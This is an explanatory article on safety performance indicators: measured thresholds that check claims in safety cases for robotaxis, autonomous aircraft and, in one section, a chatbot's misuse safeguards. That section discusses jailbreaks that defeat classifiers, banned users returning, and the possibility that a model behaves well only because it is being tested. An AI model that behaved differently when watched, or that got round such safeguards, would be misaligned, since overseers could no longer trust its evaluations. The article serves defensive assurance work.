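# Safety Performance Indicators: Checking in the Field Whether a Safety Case Still Holds

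## What is a safety performance indicator?

A safety performance indicator is a measurement, paired with a threshold, that engineers attach to one claim in the written argument that a system is safe. If the measured value is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is no longer true, and the people who rely on the argument need to revisit it. The chemical and aviation industries used the term first. UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles, defines it most precisely.

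Safety performance indicators are useful because a claim can be true at release and false a year later, even if the system itself hardly changes. Suppose a robotaxi company argues before launch that its cars keep out of closed lanes, and this is true in the few city districts where they first operate. A year later, the service has expanded to freeways, where roadworks look different and move overnight, and the cars begin driving into closed lanes. Or suppose a chatbot's maker shows in testing that a filter stops 98% of requests for help with making a dangerous pathogen. Within a year, users have shared a way of rewording such requests, and the filter stops only 80%.

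Both cases are invented, though the first resembles real incidents. Waymo, the leading operator of paid robotaxi rides in the United States, took its cars off freeways and issued a recall covering thousands of them because some had driven at speed through roadworks, as Stillman reported in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. The safety case may have had a gap from the start, rather than a claim that later stopped being true. Counting entries into closed lanes per million kilometres and comparing the rate with a limit the company had set beforehand would reveal either problem.

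### The safety case

Engineers call the written argument a safety case. UL 4600 takes its definition from Def Stan 00-56, a British defence standard, which describes a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment" (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to UL 4600, and William Widen, a law professor, point out that the standard lets whoever writes the safety case decide what "safe" means, because a vehicle counts as safe when its remaining risk is acceptable by the safety case's own definition.

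A claim in a safety case is a statement that can be true or false and that the argument depends on. Evidence, such as test results, simulations and analyses, supports the lowest-level claims. An assumption is a claim accepted as true without proof. A defeater is a reason or finding that, if true, would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument.

Many engineers draw all this as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. Claims appear as "goals" in rectangles, evidence in circles, assumptions in ovals and strategies in parallelograms. A strategy explains why the lower goals together support the higher one. The tree below follows the breakdown of a pedestrian claim in *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021), but the context, the assumption, the defeater and the particular tests are illustrative additions.

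```
GOAL 1: The car avoids pedestrians
|   Context: the streets of the launch city
|
+-- STRATEGY: argue over detecting, steering round, stopping
    |
    +-- GOAL 2: The car detects pedestrians
    |     Evidence:   detection tests on recorded street scenes
    |     Assumption: people on the street look and move
    |                 like the people in the recordings
    |     Defeater:   riders on electric scooters, whom the
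    |                 detector often misses
    |
    +-- GOAL 3: The car steers round pedestrians it detects
    |     Evidence:   simulation
    |
    +-- GOAL 4: The car stops if it cannot steer round them
          Evidence:   braking tests
```

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Volkswagen companies and two German universities, describes three ways a tree like this can fail. The evidence under a bottom goal may be weak, the sub-goals may not add up to the goal above them, or an assumption that held at design time may not hold on the road. If Goal 1 fails, somebody may be hurt. Goals near the bottom fail more often but with less serious consequences, because other safety mechanisms and margins usually keep one missed detection from becoming a collision.

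Older automotive practice makes little allowance for assumptions that become outdated. Koopman and Widen write that under ISO 26262, the general functional-safety standard for road vehicles, the industry in practice presumes a vehicle safe once it enters series production and blames any safety defect that surfaces later on faulty development or manufacturing. That simplification is tolerable when a human driver handles whatever the designers did not foresee, but a driverless car has no one to do so. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) asks whether the words "in a given operating environment" have broken the definition of a safety case, given that real environments change and nobody can define them completely.

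Safety arguments for advanced AI have much the same structure. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope in which the case holds. For systems with much more dangerous capabilities than current ones, the paper suggests arguing either that safeguards contain the danger or that the system would not use those capabilities to cause a catastrophe. The invented 98-in-100 filter result would be evidence for a safeguards argument, and the scope of that argument would implicitly include the way people phrased their requests at the time of the test.

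### The definition and its parts

UL 4600 at first described safety performance indicators only as performance metrics that relate specifically to safety. That description was so loose that it invited people to apply the label to metrics that had little to do with safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021), a blog post from June 2021, defines an indicator more tightly. It is a metric, "supported by evidence", whose comparison with a threshold serves to "condition" one of the safety case's claims. UL 4600 now uses this definition, according to Ratiu and colleagues.

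The metric is a value, often a rate over time or distance, such as incidents per million kilometres. It can also measure work done off the road, such as maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs. Koopman and Kane also allow defects per thousand lines of code and the effectiveness of peer review, since a safety case makes claims about how people built and maintain a vehicle as well as how it drives.

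"Supported by evidence" means that somebody measured the value. Even a carefully calculated failure rate does not qualify, because the calculation usually rests on the assumptions that need checking. Some values are hard to measure, such as the number of pedestrians a car failed to see. Koopman's *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) suggests that a car with three kinds of sensor that decide by majority vote can log every time one sensor is outvoted. The car still behaves safely each time, and the log gives an estimate of how often each sensor is wrong.

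Comparing the value with a threshold gives a true or false result. A camera that misses 1% of objects may be adequate in a car whose other sensors compensate for it but inadequate in a car without them, so someone has to work out how good the camera must be in that particular vehicle. Koopman and Kane allow the comparison to be as complex as needed, as long as the result is true or false. For example, it could test whether a combination of speeds and distances lies inside a safe region. They call a false result an SPI violation; "threshold crossing" is a plainer name for it.

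The last part is the claim, which the indicator "conditions" by making it depend on the comparison. The indicator supports the claim while the metric stays on the right side of the threshold, and the claim fails when the metric crosses it. Koopman's 2020 post gives an example. A design assumes that the car's internal network will lose one data packet in a million to corruption that the network detects and discards. In the field, the car is losing one packet in ten, 100,000 times the assumed rate. Each discarded packet is harmless enough on its own, because the network caught the error. But error checks are not perfect, and with that much corruption, some bad packets are very probably being accepted as good ones. The metric is the share of packets lost, the evidence is the network's own logs, the threshold is one in a million, and the failed claim is the design assumption about the network.

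### What the definition shuts out

A metric that has no threshold, or isn't tied to a claim in the safety case, is only a key performance indicator (KPI), the general business term for a number that tracks how well a product is doing. Ride comfort is the standard example. Passengers care how smoothly a car takes corners, and poor control may or may not be associated with crashes, but smoothness is only a KPI unless the safety case contains a claim that depends on it. Fuel economy is more clearly a KPI.

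Koopman and Kane hold that everything related to safety is in the safety case, so anything missing from it is by definition unrelated to safety. That is a sensible rule for writing safety cases, but it may not be true of a particular safety case, because its writers may have forgotten something. According to Koopman and Widen, emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Often the car had not hit anything but had blocked a fire engine by stopping when it could not handle the scene safely. If a safety case covered only crashes, none of its claims would address these incidents, so the count would be a performance indicator but not a safety performance indicator until somebody added a relevant claim. Applying the definition strictly therefore works only if people also look at the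 numbers it excludes.

An indicator also differs from an on-board alarm. Many vehicles carry a safety monitor that watches the vehicle's own state and shuts something down when a limit is passed. Some crossings of an indicator's threshold will trigger such a shutdown, but others can't be detected from a single car's data. Koopman and Kane use the example of a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. One incident in one car doesn't show that the fleet is over budget, since it may be the one the budget allows. If the fleet drives 300 million kilometres, the budget allows three incidents. If twelve cars have one each, the fleet is well over budget, but no car has recorded more than one. Detecting the excess requires adding up the incidents across the fleet and dividing by its exposure (the amount of use over which the events are counted).

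Indicators can also reveal problems that a car's own protections hide. Koopman's 2020 post describes two redundant computers, where one takes over if the other crashes. If one of them crashed every ten minutes, a passenger could ride all day without noticing. If the safety case assumed one crash a year, the real rate would be more than 50,000 times higher. If both computers had this fault and failed independently, the risk of both being down at once would grow roughly with the square of the crash rate, to well over two billion times what the engineers calculated. Even then, the car may raise no alarm if one computer has always been working.

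### Why an uncrossed threshold proves so little

Engineers choose an indicator's threshold so that the metric must stay on the right side of it if the claim is true. For example, if the car detects pedestrians as well as the safety case claims, the measured miss rate has to stay below the limit. A metric on the wrong side of its threshold therefore shows that the claim is false, but a metric on the right side doesn't show that the claim is true. Ratiu and colleagues make the same point by describing an indicator as an underspecified estimate of the claim's negation, meaning that it detects some of the ways the claim can fail and misses others.

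In the sensor vote, suppose people in a new kind of reflective clothing confuse the camera, the radar and the lidar (a laser scanner) alike. All three miss the person, so the log records no outvoted sensor. The indicator looks excellent even though the claim "the car detects pedestrians" is false. A crash from the same list of robotaxi failures is similar. Koopman and Widen recount that a robotaxi following a long articulated bus tracked the front half, discarded its own detection of the back half, and drove into it. An indicator that counted undetected vehicles might have shown no problem, because the sensors had detected the back half and the fault lay in what the software did next.

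Indicators can also miss a failed claim because none is attached to it. A full safety case is large, and Ratiu and colleagues accept that engineers can feasibly attach indicators to only some of its claims. They suggest watching for losses at the level of the whole vehicle that occur when no indicator lower in the tree has crossed its threshold. Such a loss means that the set of indicators is incomplete.

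Crossing a threshold is stronger evidence about a claim than staying within it, though Koopman and Kane's word "falsified" is a little strong in practice. The word is right when the threshold restates the claim and the measurement is good, as in the packet example. But a miscalibrated sensor, or bad luck in a small number of events, can push a metric over the threshold even when the claim is true. It is safer to treat a crossing as evidence against the claim, often strong evidence, which somebody has to explain.

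### Where the term came from

Industrial safety specialists used the term "safety performance indicator" well before anyone applied it to self-driving cars. OECD's *Guidance on Developing Safety Performance Indicators For Industry*, which covers accidents at chemical plants and similar sites, sets out a seven-step programme based on the experience of British firms that had worked with the Health and Safety Executive, the UK's workplace safety regulator. It lists many targets, with outcome indicators and activities indicators, and each enterprise is meant to choose a few. The Dutch public health institute RIVM recommends developing indicators for major accidents from a list of 30 criteria, including that an indicator should have a causal link with the risk. In aviation, July 2013 guidance from ICAO (2013), the UN's civil aviation agency, describes the types of indicator and a process for defining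 and reviewing them.

In aviation, safety performance indicators cover the operational phase and the activities of a safety management system, the organisation's routine for finding and controlling hazards. Koopman and Kane note that UL 4600 widened the term to include technical metrics and metrics from the design cycle. UL 4600 also made the term stricter, since the 2021 definition accepts a metric only if it can contradict a particular claim, while the older guidance asks for a sensible relation to risk.

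### UL 4600 and its sixteenth chapter

Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit safety standards body now called UL Standards & Engagement, publishes UL 4600, the *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*. The standard applies to vehicles that drive with no human supervision. It prescribes topics that a safety case must address but does not list tests, and UL states that it contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it," Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

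Chapters 5 to 17, the core of the document, consist of numbered clauses, each with "prompt elements" that spell out what the safety case should cover. Ratiu and colleagues list five kinds: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended, and pitfall, which warns of a known mistake. The lists are deliberately open-ended. According to the scope statement of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to add their own items.

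For example, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the voting draft requires a maker who claims that the car's perception performs acceptably to support the claim with at least two metrics, the rate of missed objects and the rate of ghost objects. The maker decides how low these rates must be and argues for those limits in the safety case.

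Chapter 16 is the one on metrics and safety performance indicators, and Ratiu and colleagues give its outline:

- Clause 16.1.1 makes indicators a mandatory part of the safety case.
- Clauses 16.2.1 to 16.2.5 cover how the maker defines them, and a note there rules out relying only on counts of past harm.
- Clause 16.3.1 covers the collection of threshold crossings and metric data.
- Clause 16.3.2 covers improving the vehicle in the light of those data.
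- Clause 16.3.3 covers the use of other data, outside the indicators, to check and improve how well the indicators predict.

Clause 16.3.3 partly addresses the problem of the blocked fire engines, because it requires someone to keep monitoring numbers that do not yet count as indicators. Koopman's 2020 post sorts the standard's indicators into four groups. The first covers the behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as collisions or broken traffic rules. The second tracks whether hazards and faults occur more often than the designers assumed, and includes the packets and the crashing computer. The third counts surprises, such as an object that flickers between two classifications. The fourth measures how often the car uses its fail-safes and how often they work. If the safety case assumes a 99% success rate and the rate in the field is 90%, unprotected failures are ten times as frequent as the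 argument allows.

Requirements for indicators also appear outside chapter 16. A maker has to use indicators where evidence is hard to reproduce and link their data to the exact configuration of the vehicle that produced it. The maker also has to consider updating the indicators whenever a software update changes the vehicle, because a threshold worked out for one version of the software may be wrong for the next.

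The current edition of UL 4600 is the third, from March 2023. UL announced the first on 1 April 2020 (UL, 2020), and the second followed on 15 March 2022 (UL, 2022). The third edition added autonomous trucks (*Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, UL Standards & Engagement, 2023), which were originally due for a separate document, UL 4600-2 (Fratrik and Nneji, 2020). As of August 2026, the document history in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* still ended with the 2023 edition, although Koopman had expected an update every year or two (*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*).

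The standard requires an independent assessor, who may work for the maker and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The assessor reports how far the maker has met the standard, but the maker does not have to publish the contents of the safety case. A company can therefore conform fully to chapter 16 without disclosing its thresholds or whether they have been crossed.

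## How is an indicator derived from a safety argument?

UL 4600 requires a maker to have indicators but leaves the maker to work out which ones. According to *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023), many engineers monitor whatever data the vehicle already produces or rely on their own judgement. Those choices may be good, but it is hard to show that they are enough. An engineer who starts from the safety case can at least show which claim each indicator checks and which claims have no indicator.

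Researchers have published at least three methods that start from the safety case. Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) knew of none in wide use when they wrote *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*. The published accounts apply the methods to worked examples rather than to fleets in service, so there is little evidence yet about which one produces the best indicators.

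### Looking for what could contradict the argument

In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method, engineers go through the safety case one element at a time before the system enters service. For each element, they ask whether anything that could foreseeably happen in operation would defeat it. They record each such possibility as a challenge, meaning a defeater that hasn't come true yet. Then they name the counter-evidence, meaning the observations that would show the challenge had come true. Finally, they decide what to monitor, which criterion to judge the data by, and which value or event (the "trigger") will count as counter-evidence.

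Their example is a self-driving car with a component that detects objects. The safety case claims that this component satisfies a particular safety requirement. One branch of the argument rests on test results, together with claims that the test cases cover the conditions the car will meet and that the test vehicle resembles the real one. The other branch rests on how engineers designed and built the component. For the claim that the component satisfies the requirement, the steps come out like this:

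- **Challenge:** the performance observed on the road does not satisfy the requirement.
- **Counter-evidence:** measurements of detection performance in operation.
- **Monitor:** the number of pedestrians that cars across the whole fleet fail to detect.
- **Criterion:** missed detections per 1,000 miles.
- **Trigger:** a rate more than 10% above the rate in the test results.

The margin is 10% because the component did much better in testing than required. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the requirement allows five missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles and the tests found two. The trigger is then 2.2. Even at 2.3, a fleet easily meets the requirement, so there is no need to react to every small excess over the test rate. But an excess of more than 10% suggests that the road differs from the tests in some way, and the tests are a large part of the reason for believing the claim.

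So crossing the trigger disproves the claim that the car detects pedestrians about as well on the road as it did in testing, but the component may still meet its requirement. The 10% margin also only works because the test result was far enough below the limit. If the tests had found 4.8 misses against a limit of five, a 10% margin would put the trigger at 5.28, and the component would break its requirement before anybody got a warning. Engineers could easily make this mistake if they copy the 10% into another safety case without checking the gap between test result and requirement.

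Other parts of the same argument lead to different kinds of monitor. The claim that the test cases are sufficient fails if the cars meet conditions that the tests left out, so the monitor compares light levels, surfaces and colours in the camera images with those in the test images. The claim that the test vehicle is representative fails if somebody later fits a new sensor or processor, so the monitor is the stream of vehicle change reports. A software update could mean that the car no longer runs the software whose development the safety case describes, so the trigger is an unapproved version number. Elsewhere in the wider safety case, a camera counts as a problem once six months have passed since its last calibration. Several of these monitors need no sensor and involve no rate. For example, a single change report filed by a mechanic is enough to set off the trigger.

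A car can't count the pedestrians it failed to detect, so this monitor has to rely on a proxy, as the log of outvoted sensors does. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, suggest having the detector's developers propose the proxies. One option is to run several versions of the detection model and measure how much their outputs disagree. Another is to log conditions known to affect perception, such as darkness, bad weather and speed. Using a proxy also means claiming in the safety case that it rises when the miss rate rises, and that claim needs evidence too.

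### Dividing a safety target among the parts

A monitor tied to a claim shows which part of the argument may have failed but not how much more dangerous the system has become. Denney and Pai (2024) try to measure that increase in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. Their example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensor data, and a controller keeps it near the centreline. The accident to avoid is a lateral runway overrun, in which the aircraft leaves the side of the runway.

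Denney and Pai start from a target level of safety, which is the highest acceptable probability of the accident per unit of exposure. They take one overrun in a million taxi operations. They then lay out the paths to the accident in a bow tie diagram, with causes on the left, the hazard in the middle and the accident on the right. Barriers, which are the protective measures, sit between them. A simplified version looks like this:

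```
CAUSE                                HAZARD             ACCIDENT

Controller steers
away from the line --[failover]--+
                                 |
                                 +--> Aircraft    --[emergency--> Aircraft
                                 |    too far       braking]      leaves the
Centreline markings              |    from the                    side of the
hidden or invisible --[failover]-+    centreline                  runway
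```

Each cause has a probability, and each barrier has an "integrity", the probability that it works when needed. Engineers split the overall target into a target for each cause and each barrier, so that the aircraft meets the overall target if every part meets its own. They then get the indicators by turning each of these probabilities into a count over some exposure. For the whole system, the indicator is at most one overrun per million taxi operations.

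Denney and Pai next narrow the target to a particular situation, slow taxiing at dusk on a wet runway with poor visibility and no crosswind. If 10% of taxi operations happen in such conditions, they set the limit for them at one overrun in 100,000 operations. A million operations would include 100,000 of this kind, so this limit uses the entire allowance of one overrun per million on a single situation. A real allocation would have to leave some of that allowance for the other 90% of operations.

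The barrier they work through is the perception failover, which is supposed to disengage the neural network when its position estimate goes wrong. In 32 flight tests it worked 24 times, so its estimated integrity is 24/32, or 0.75. To get an indicator from this, Denney and Pai add one standard deviation to the estimate, which gives about 0.825, and look for an operating record that is roughly that good. They settle on at least eight successes in ten operations, or equivalently at most two failures, though a barrier exactly as good as the tests suggested would cross that threshold nearly half the time. (Eight in ten is 0.8, so they have rounded slightly in the barrier's favour.)

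Now suppose the aircraft is in service and the failover fails four times in ten operations. The metric has crossed its threshold, and the next step is to find out what that does to the risk. Denney and Pai use Bayesian updating, which here amounts to pooling the test record with the operating record:

- Tests: 24 successes out of 32.
- Operation: 6 successes out of 10.
- Combined: 30 successes out of 42, or 0.714.

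The estimate falls only from 0.75 to 0.714, even though the barrier worked 60% of the time in service, because the tests supply most of the data. The four failures also raise the estimated probability that the centreline markings are hidden. The failover is needed only when the markings are hidden, so they must have been hidden at least four times. Before deployment, the engineers had put this probability at 0.05, equivalent to 10 cases in 200 operations. Adding four cases in ten operations gives 14 in 210, or 0.067.

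With both revised numbers in the risk model, the probability of an overrun rises by a factor of 1.49, from about 1.6 in 100,000 to about 2.4 in 100,000. But aviation engineers sort risks into a five-by-five grid of probability and severity, and both values fall in the same low-risk cell. A safety manager who looked only at the risk category would therefore miss the increase.

Most of the increase comes from hidden markings, whose probability rose by a factor of 1.33. The barrier's failure probability rose by a factor of 1.14, from 0.25 to 0.286. Together these would raise the total by a factor of 1.52. The actual increase is slightly smaller, presumably because the path through the controller malfunction stayed the same.

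The example is an illustration, and its numbers aren't fully consistent. The starting risk of 1.6 in 100,000 is already above the target of one in a million, although Denney and Pai assume that it meets the target. They also count every operation without a failed handover as a success, including any in which the markings were visible and the failover wasn't needed. If the markings were hidden only four times, the barrier failed every time it was needed, and pooling four failures out of four with the test record gives an integrity of 0.667 instead of 0.714. An indicator for a barrier should therefore measure exposure by the number of times the barrier was needed, which may be much harder to count than operations.

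### Practical drift

Denney and Pai imagine that the failover in the example deteriorated because somebody wanted to get aircraft off the runway faster and so let the neural network stay in control for longer before the failover stepped in. They call this practical drift, in which people gradually relax a system's protections, usually for sensible operational reasons, while the risk rises above the approved level. Because accidents are rare, months of uneventful operation make each relaxation seem harmless. Denney and Pai compare practical drift to driving with the flow of traffic above the speed limit, which often goes fine but is riskier in general.

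Practical drift comes from changes that operators make within the system. A change in the environment, such as worse weather or more faded runway markings, would instead raise the probability of a cause without weakening a barrier.

Indicators can catch practical drift only if nobody relaxes them along with the system. Denney and Pai insist that the failover metric keep counting violations of the original requirement, even after the operators adopt a looser one. If it counted violations of the looser requirement instead, the count would stay at zero while the margin disappeared.

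One relaxation may still be acceptable, and in Denney and Pai's example the overall risk category remains low after the failover change. Then the operators also allow larger deviations from the centreline, which delays the emergency braking. With an assumed braking integrity of about 0.96, the probability of an overrun rises to 24 in 100,000, which is fifteen times the baseline and above the target. This can happen before any aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai therefore suggest tracking the ratio of current risk to approved risk in addition to the individual indicators. If that ratio rises over successive periods, practical drift is a likely explanation, even if each step was too small to cause concern.

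### Starting with the claims experts are unsure about

Both of these methods can produce long lists of things to monitor, and a maker has to decide where to spend effort. Laxman and colleagues, most of them at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, have experts score the claims first and then look for indicators only where the experts are unsure. They use Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of reasoning about evidence that treats "I don't know" separately from "probably not". For each claim at the bottom of the argument, an expert gives two scores between 0 and 1. The decision score is how far the expert accepts the claim, where 0.5 means undecided, and the confidence score is how much information the expert has to go on. The scores convert as follows:

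- Belief = decision − (1 − confidence) / 2
- Disbelief = (1 + confidence) / 2 − decision
- Uncertainty = 1 − belief − disbelief

If a combination gives a negative belief or disbelief, Laxman and colleagues adjust the decision score until it doesn't.

The example is a driving feature that takes a car through roadworks. One claim is that the car first detects an object early enough to avoid hitting it. The decision score was 0.5 and the confidence score 0.6, which gives a belief of 0.3, a disbelief of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.4. The team had set a tolerance of 0.2, so this claim needed more work, as did a claim about the car's control variables and one about varied road conditions. Two other claims came out at exactly 0.2 and passed.

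In these formulas, belief and disbelief always add up to the confidence score, so uncertainty is one minus confidence, and the decision score doesn't affect which claims get attention. If an expert were 90% confident that a claim was almost certainly false, the claim's uncertainty would be 0.1 and it would pass the filter. A sensible team would notice the large disbelief, but the ranking alone wouldn't reveal it.

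Laxman and colleagues also combine the scores up the tree. Where a claim needs all its sub-claims, they multiply the sub-claims' beliefs together. The top claim, that the car gets through roadworks safely, ends up with a belief of 0.017 and a disbelief of 0.55, even though none of the bottom claims had a decision score below 0.5. Multiplication lowers belief in any argument with many parts. For example, ten sub-claims with a belief of 0.9 each give their parent a belief of 0.35. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI, reported in slides for a talk that Graydon and Holloway of NASA had examined 12 proposals for putting numbers on confidence in safety cases and shown that all of them could give implausible results. Rushby (2017) included Dempster-Shafer methods among proposals of this kind. The number for the top claim therefore deserves little weight, but this doesn't affect the choice of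 indicators, since the roadworks example selects claims by the scores at the bottom.

The search for defeaters that follows is probably more useful than the scores. The team lists the defeaters of each uncertain claim and tries to answer each one with new evidence or a new claim. Defeaters that can't be answered without data from the road get indicators. For example, the claim about the control variables would fail if the controller's output hit its upper or lower limit, since the car could then no longer steer or brake as hard as the software required. Each limit therefore got its own indicator. For the claim about early detection, the team went directly to an indicator, the rate at which the car first detects objects with too little time left before a collision.

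Laxman and colleagues derive four indicators but give their thresholds only as symbols, such as "SPI1 THRESH". Their method helps decide what to measure, but not where to set the thresholds. The runway method is stronger there, because a threshold can be calculated from the target if someone can assign believable probabilities to the causes and barriers.

### The same steps for a chatbot

The safety argument for a chatbot that could help people cause large-scale harm has few physical barriers and few believable probabilities to draw on, so searching for challenges is the easiest method to transfer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such an argument for a hypothetical developer. The safeguards include training the model to refuse, software classifiers that block harmful requests and responses, identity checks, account bans,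 and payments to people who report jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards). Before release, a red team (people hired to break the safeguards) tries to get the chatbot to answer a set of harmful requests. The developer records how long this takes and uses the times to estimate how much the chatbot would raise the risk of a disaster caused by novices. The developer claims that this added risk stays below a limit.

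In this scheme, the red team keeps looking for jailbreaks after release, including ones that strangers post or sell online, and the developer keeps updating the risk estimate. Much as in the runway calculation, one figure for overall risk depends on how well the parts perform. Indicators from the field are still useful because the estimate depends on claims about users that the red team can't check by itself.

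*Author's illustration. The claims paraphrase Clymer and colleagues; the other columns, including the numbers, are inventions that apply Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's steps.*

| Claim | Challenge from operation | Counter-evidence and monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test requests are representative of what users ask for on the harmful pathway | Users ask for kinds of help that the test set lacks | Requests that the classifiers flag, which experts sort by type | Share of flagged requests that fit no type in the test set | More than 5% in a month |
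| The red-team tests don't overstate how long the safeguards hold people up | Outsiders find faster ways through | Jailbreaks from bounty reports, forums and black markets | Time an outsider needs to get the test requests answered | Less than the fastest red-team member needed |
| The tests don't overstate the time that account bans cost | Banned users come back sooner than expected | New accounts that investigators trace to banned users | Median time from ban to return | Shorter than the delay the developer assumed |
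| The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month | Fixes take longer than planned | Dates in the incident log | Days since the developer identified the rising risk | 20 days without a complete fix |
| The safeguards stay in place throughout the deployment | An update disables or weakens a classifier | Configuration records and live traffic logs | Share of traffic that passes through approved versions of both classifiers | Anything below 100% |

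The last row closely resembles the unapproved software version in the car. The fourth row's trigger comes from the argument itself. Clymer and colleagues call their one-month limit arbitrary, but they check it with a simulation in which a jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, because a novice needs a long time to do anything dangerous with the answers. A month is therefore short enough, and a trigger at 20 days leaves ten days to restrict access if the fix isn't working. The same row would be useless for a threat that someone could carry out in a few days.

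The 5% in the first row has no such justification. To justify it, the developer would need to work out how much the risk estimate changes when the test set omits some kinds of request, just as the 10% margin for the car depends on how far the test results beat the requirement. The first row also misses requests in a form that none of the classifiers recognises, because its log contains only requests they flagged. The second row partly compensates because its data come from outside the chatbot. If an outsider sells a working jailbreak, the developer can find out even if the classifiers never flagged its use.

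### Judging whether there are enough indicators

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's main argument for their approach is that its explicit links make it possible to justify the set of indicators. A reviewer can go through the safety case and check that each element has either a monitor or a reason for not having one. Their published extract contains no challenge to the claims that the design decisions were appropriate and the development process was rigorous. That is defensible because events on the road can't change how engineers worked during development. A run of software faults might still reveal that they had worked badly, and the extract covers this possibility indirectly with bug reports.

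Denney and Pai want to automate part of the check. They define two conditions for a set of indicators to be consistent with an argument. The argument has to contain the reasoning behind every indicator, so that nobody measures something without knowing why it matters. Every quantity in the argument also has to have a counterpart among the measurements, so that no stated probability goes unmonitored. A tool could test both conditions, but it would cover only the parts of the argument that contain quantities. It would miss the claim that the test vehicle resembles the real one, for example, because that claim has no probability attached. An argument with very few numbers would also satisfy the second condition easily.

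The share of claims with an indicator is a poor measure of coverage for a similar reason. An engineer can split one claim into six small ones, give each an indicator and report much better coverage without learning anything more about the system. Schubert and colleagues treat the level of detail as a design decision, which seems right. Coverage should reflect whether some indicator would reveal each plausible way for the argument to fail, so defeaters are a better unit to count than claims.

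All three methods can miss defeaters because they depend on engineers to imagine what might go wrong, and people who have just spent a year building an argument may not be the best at attacking it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) quotes researchers who recommend a systematic search, partly to counteract confirmation bias. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for Britain's defence laboratory Dstl, suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. Schubert and colleagues add a bottom-up search, in which the experts on each component explain how it tends to fail, because a top-down analysis often contains assumptions that only those experts would notice.

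The set of indicators also needs revisiting after release. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, observe that existing frameworks for continuous monitoring need triggers defined in advance and don't handle changes of context well. They reviewed 46 papers and propose a standard record for each defeater, which would include who raised it, its scope, the monitoring that applies, what should prompt a reassessment and the remaining risk. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy likewise expect periodic reviews to look for additional monitors. The University of York's current guidance on safety cases, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers only activities before deployment, so a maker following it could easily miss this work.

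With such records, a reviewer can check whether each defeater has an indicator, has been answered by other evidence, or has been accepted by the maker as a remaining doubt. One important claim in the chatbot's safety case is that the model behaves in deployment as it did in testing, and didn't behave well merely because it was being tested. Clymer and colleagues support this claim with expert reasoning about what current models can do. None of the indicators in the table's five rows would show that the claim was false, so a reviewer would have to judge that reasoning on its merits.

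## What separates leading from lagging indicators?

Safety engineers call an indicator leading if it is meant to change before harm occurs, and lagging if it counts harm or losses that have already occurred. A mechanic's change report, for example, can serve as a leading indicator because it may reveal an untested sensor on the day it is fitted, before anyone is hurt. A count of runway overruns is lagging because it changes only after an accident.

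### Place on the path to harm

The label depends on which harm someone wants to predict. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian because its camera lens was dirty:

```
dirty lens --> missed pedestrian --> late braking --> collision --> death
```

The missed detection comes after the dirty lens and before the collision, so it is both a lagging and a leading indicator. A collision can also be a leading event, because a fleet's minor collisions give some idea of how often to expect a fatal one.

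This is why published sources give the same event different labels. Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report by the transport research company TRL for the UK government, count near misses as leading. An American report on trucks, *Naturalistic Driving Data Baseline for Automated Driving System-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2021), counts near crashes as lagging, because they are outcomes that an automated truck should avoid. It uses "leading" only for measures of how well human drivers drive. Both usages are reasonable, but readers comparing the reports need to know which harm each report's labels are relative to.

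Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, object that the split puts both observed and statistically inferred outcomes in the lagging group. For example, a collision rate is a count divided by exposure, whereas an estimate of collision risk from miles driven without a failure also depends on statistical assumptions. A safety case that uses an inferred figure has to justify those assumptions too.

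### What each kind is good for

A lagging indicator measures the harm itself, so it is clearly relevant, but serious harm is rare. Perren and colleagues start from the death rate on Britain's urban roads, 4.84 per billion vehicle miles. To show with 95% confidence that low-speed automated vehicles are no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 612 million miles without a death. A hundred vehicles running day and night at 20 mph would need almost 35 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take almost 20 billion miles, or more than 1,100 years for the same fleet. Developers change the software far more often than that, so the estimate would apply to a version of the vehicle no longer in use.

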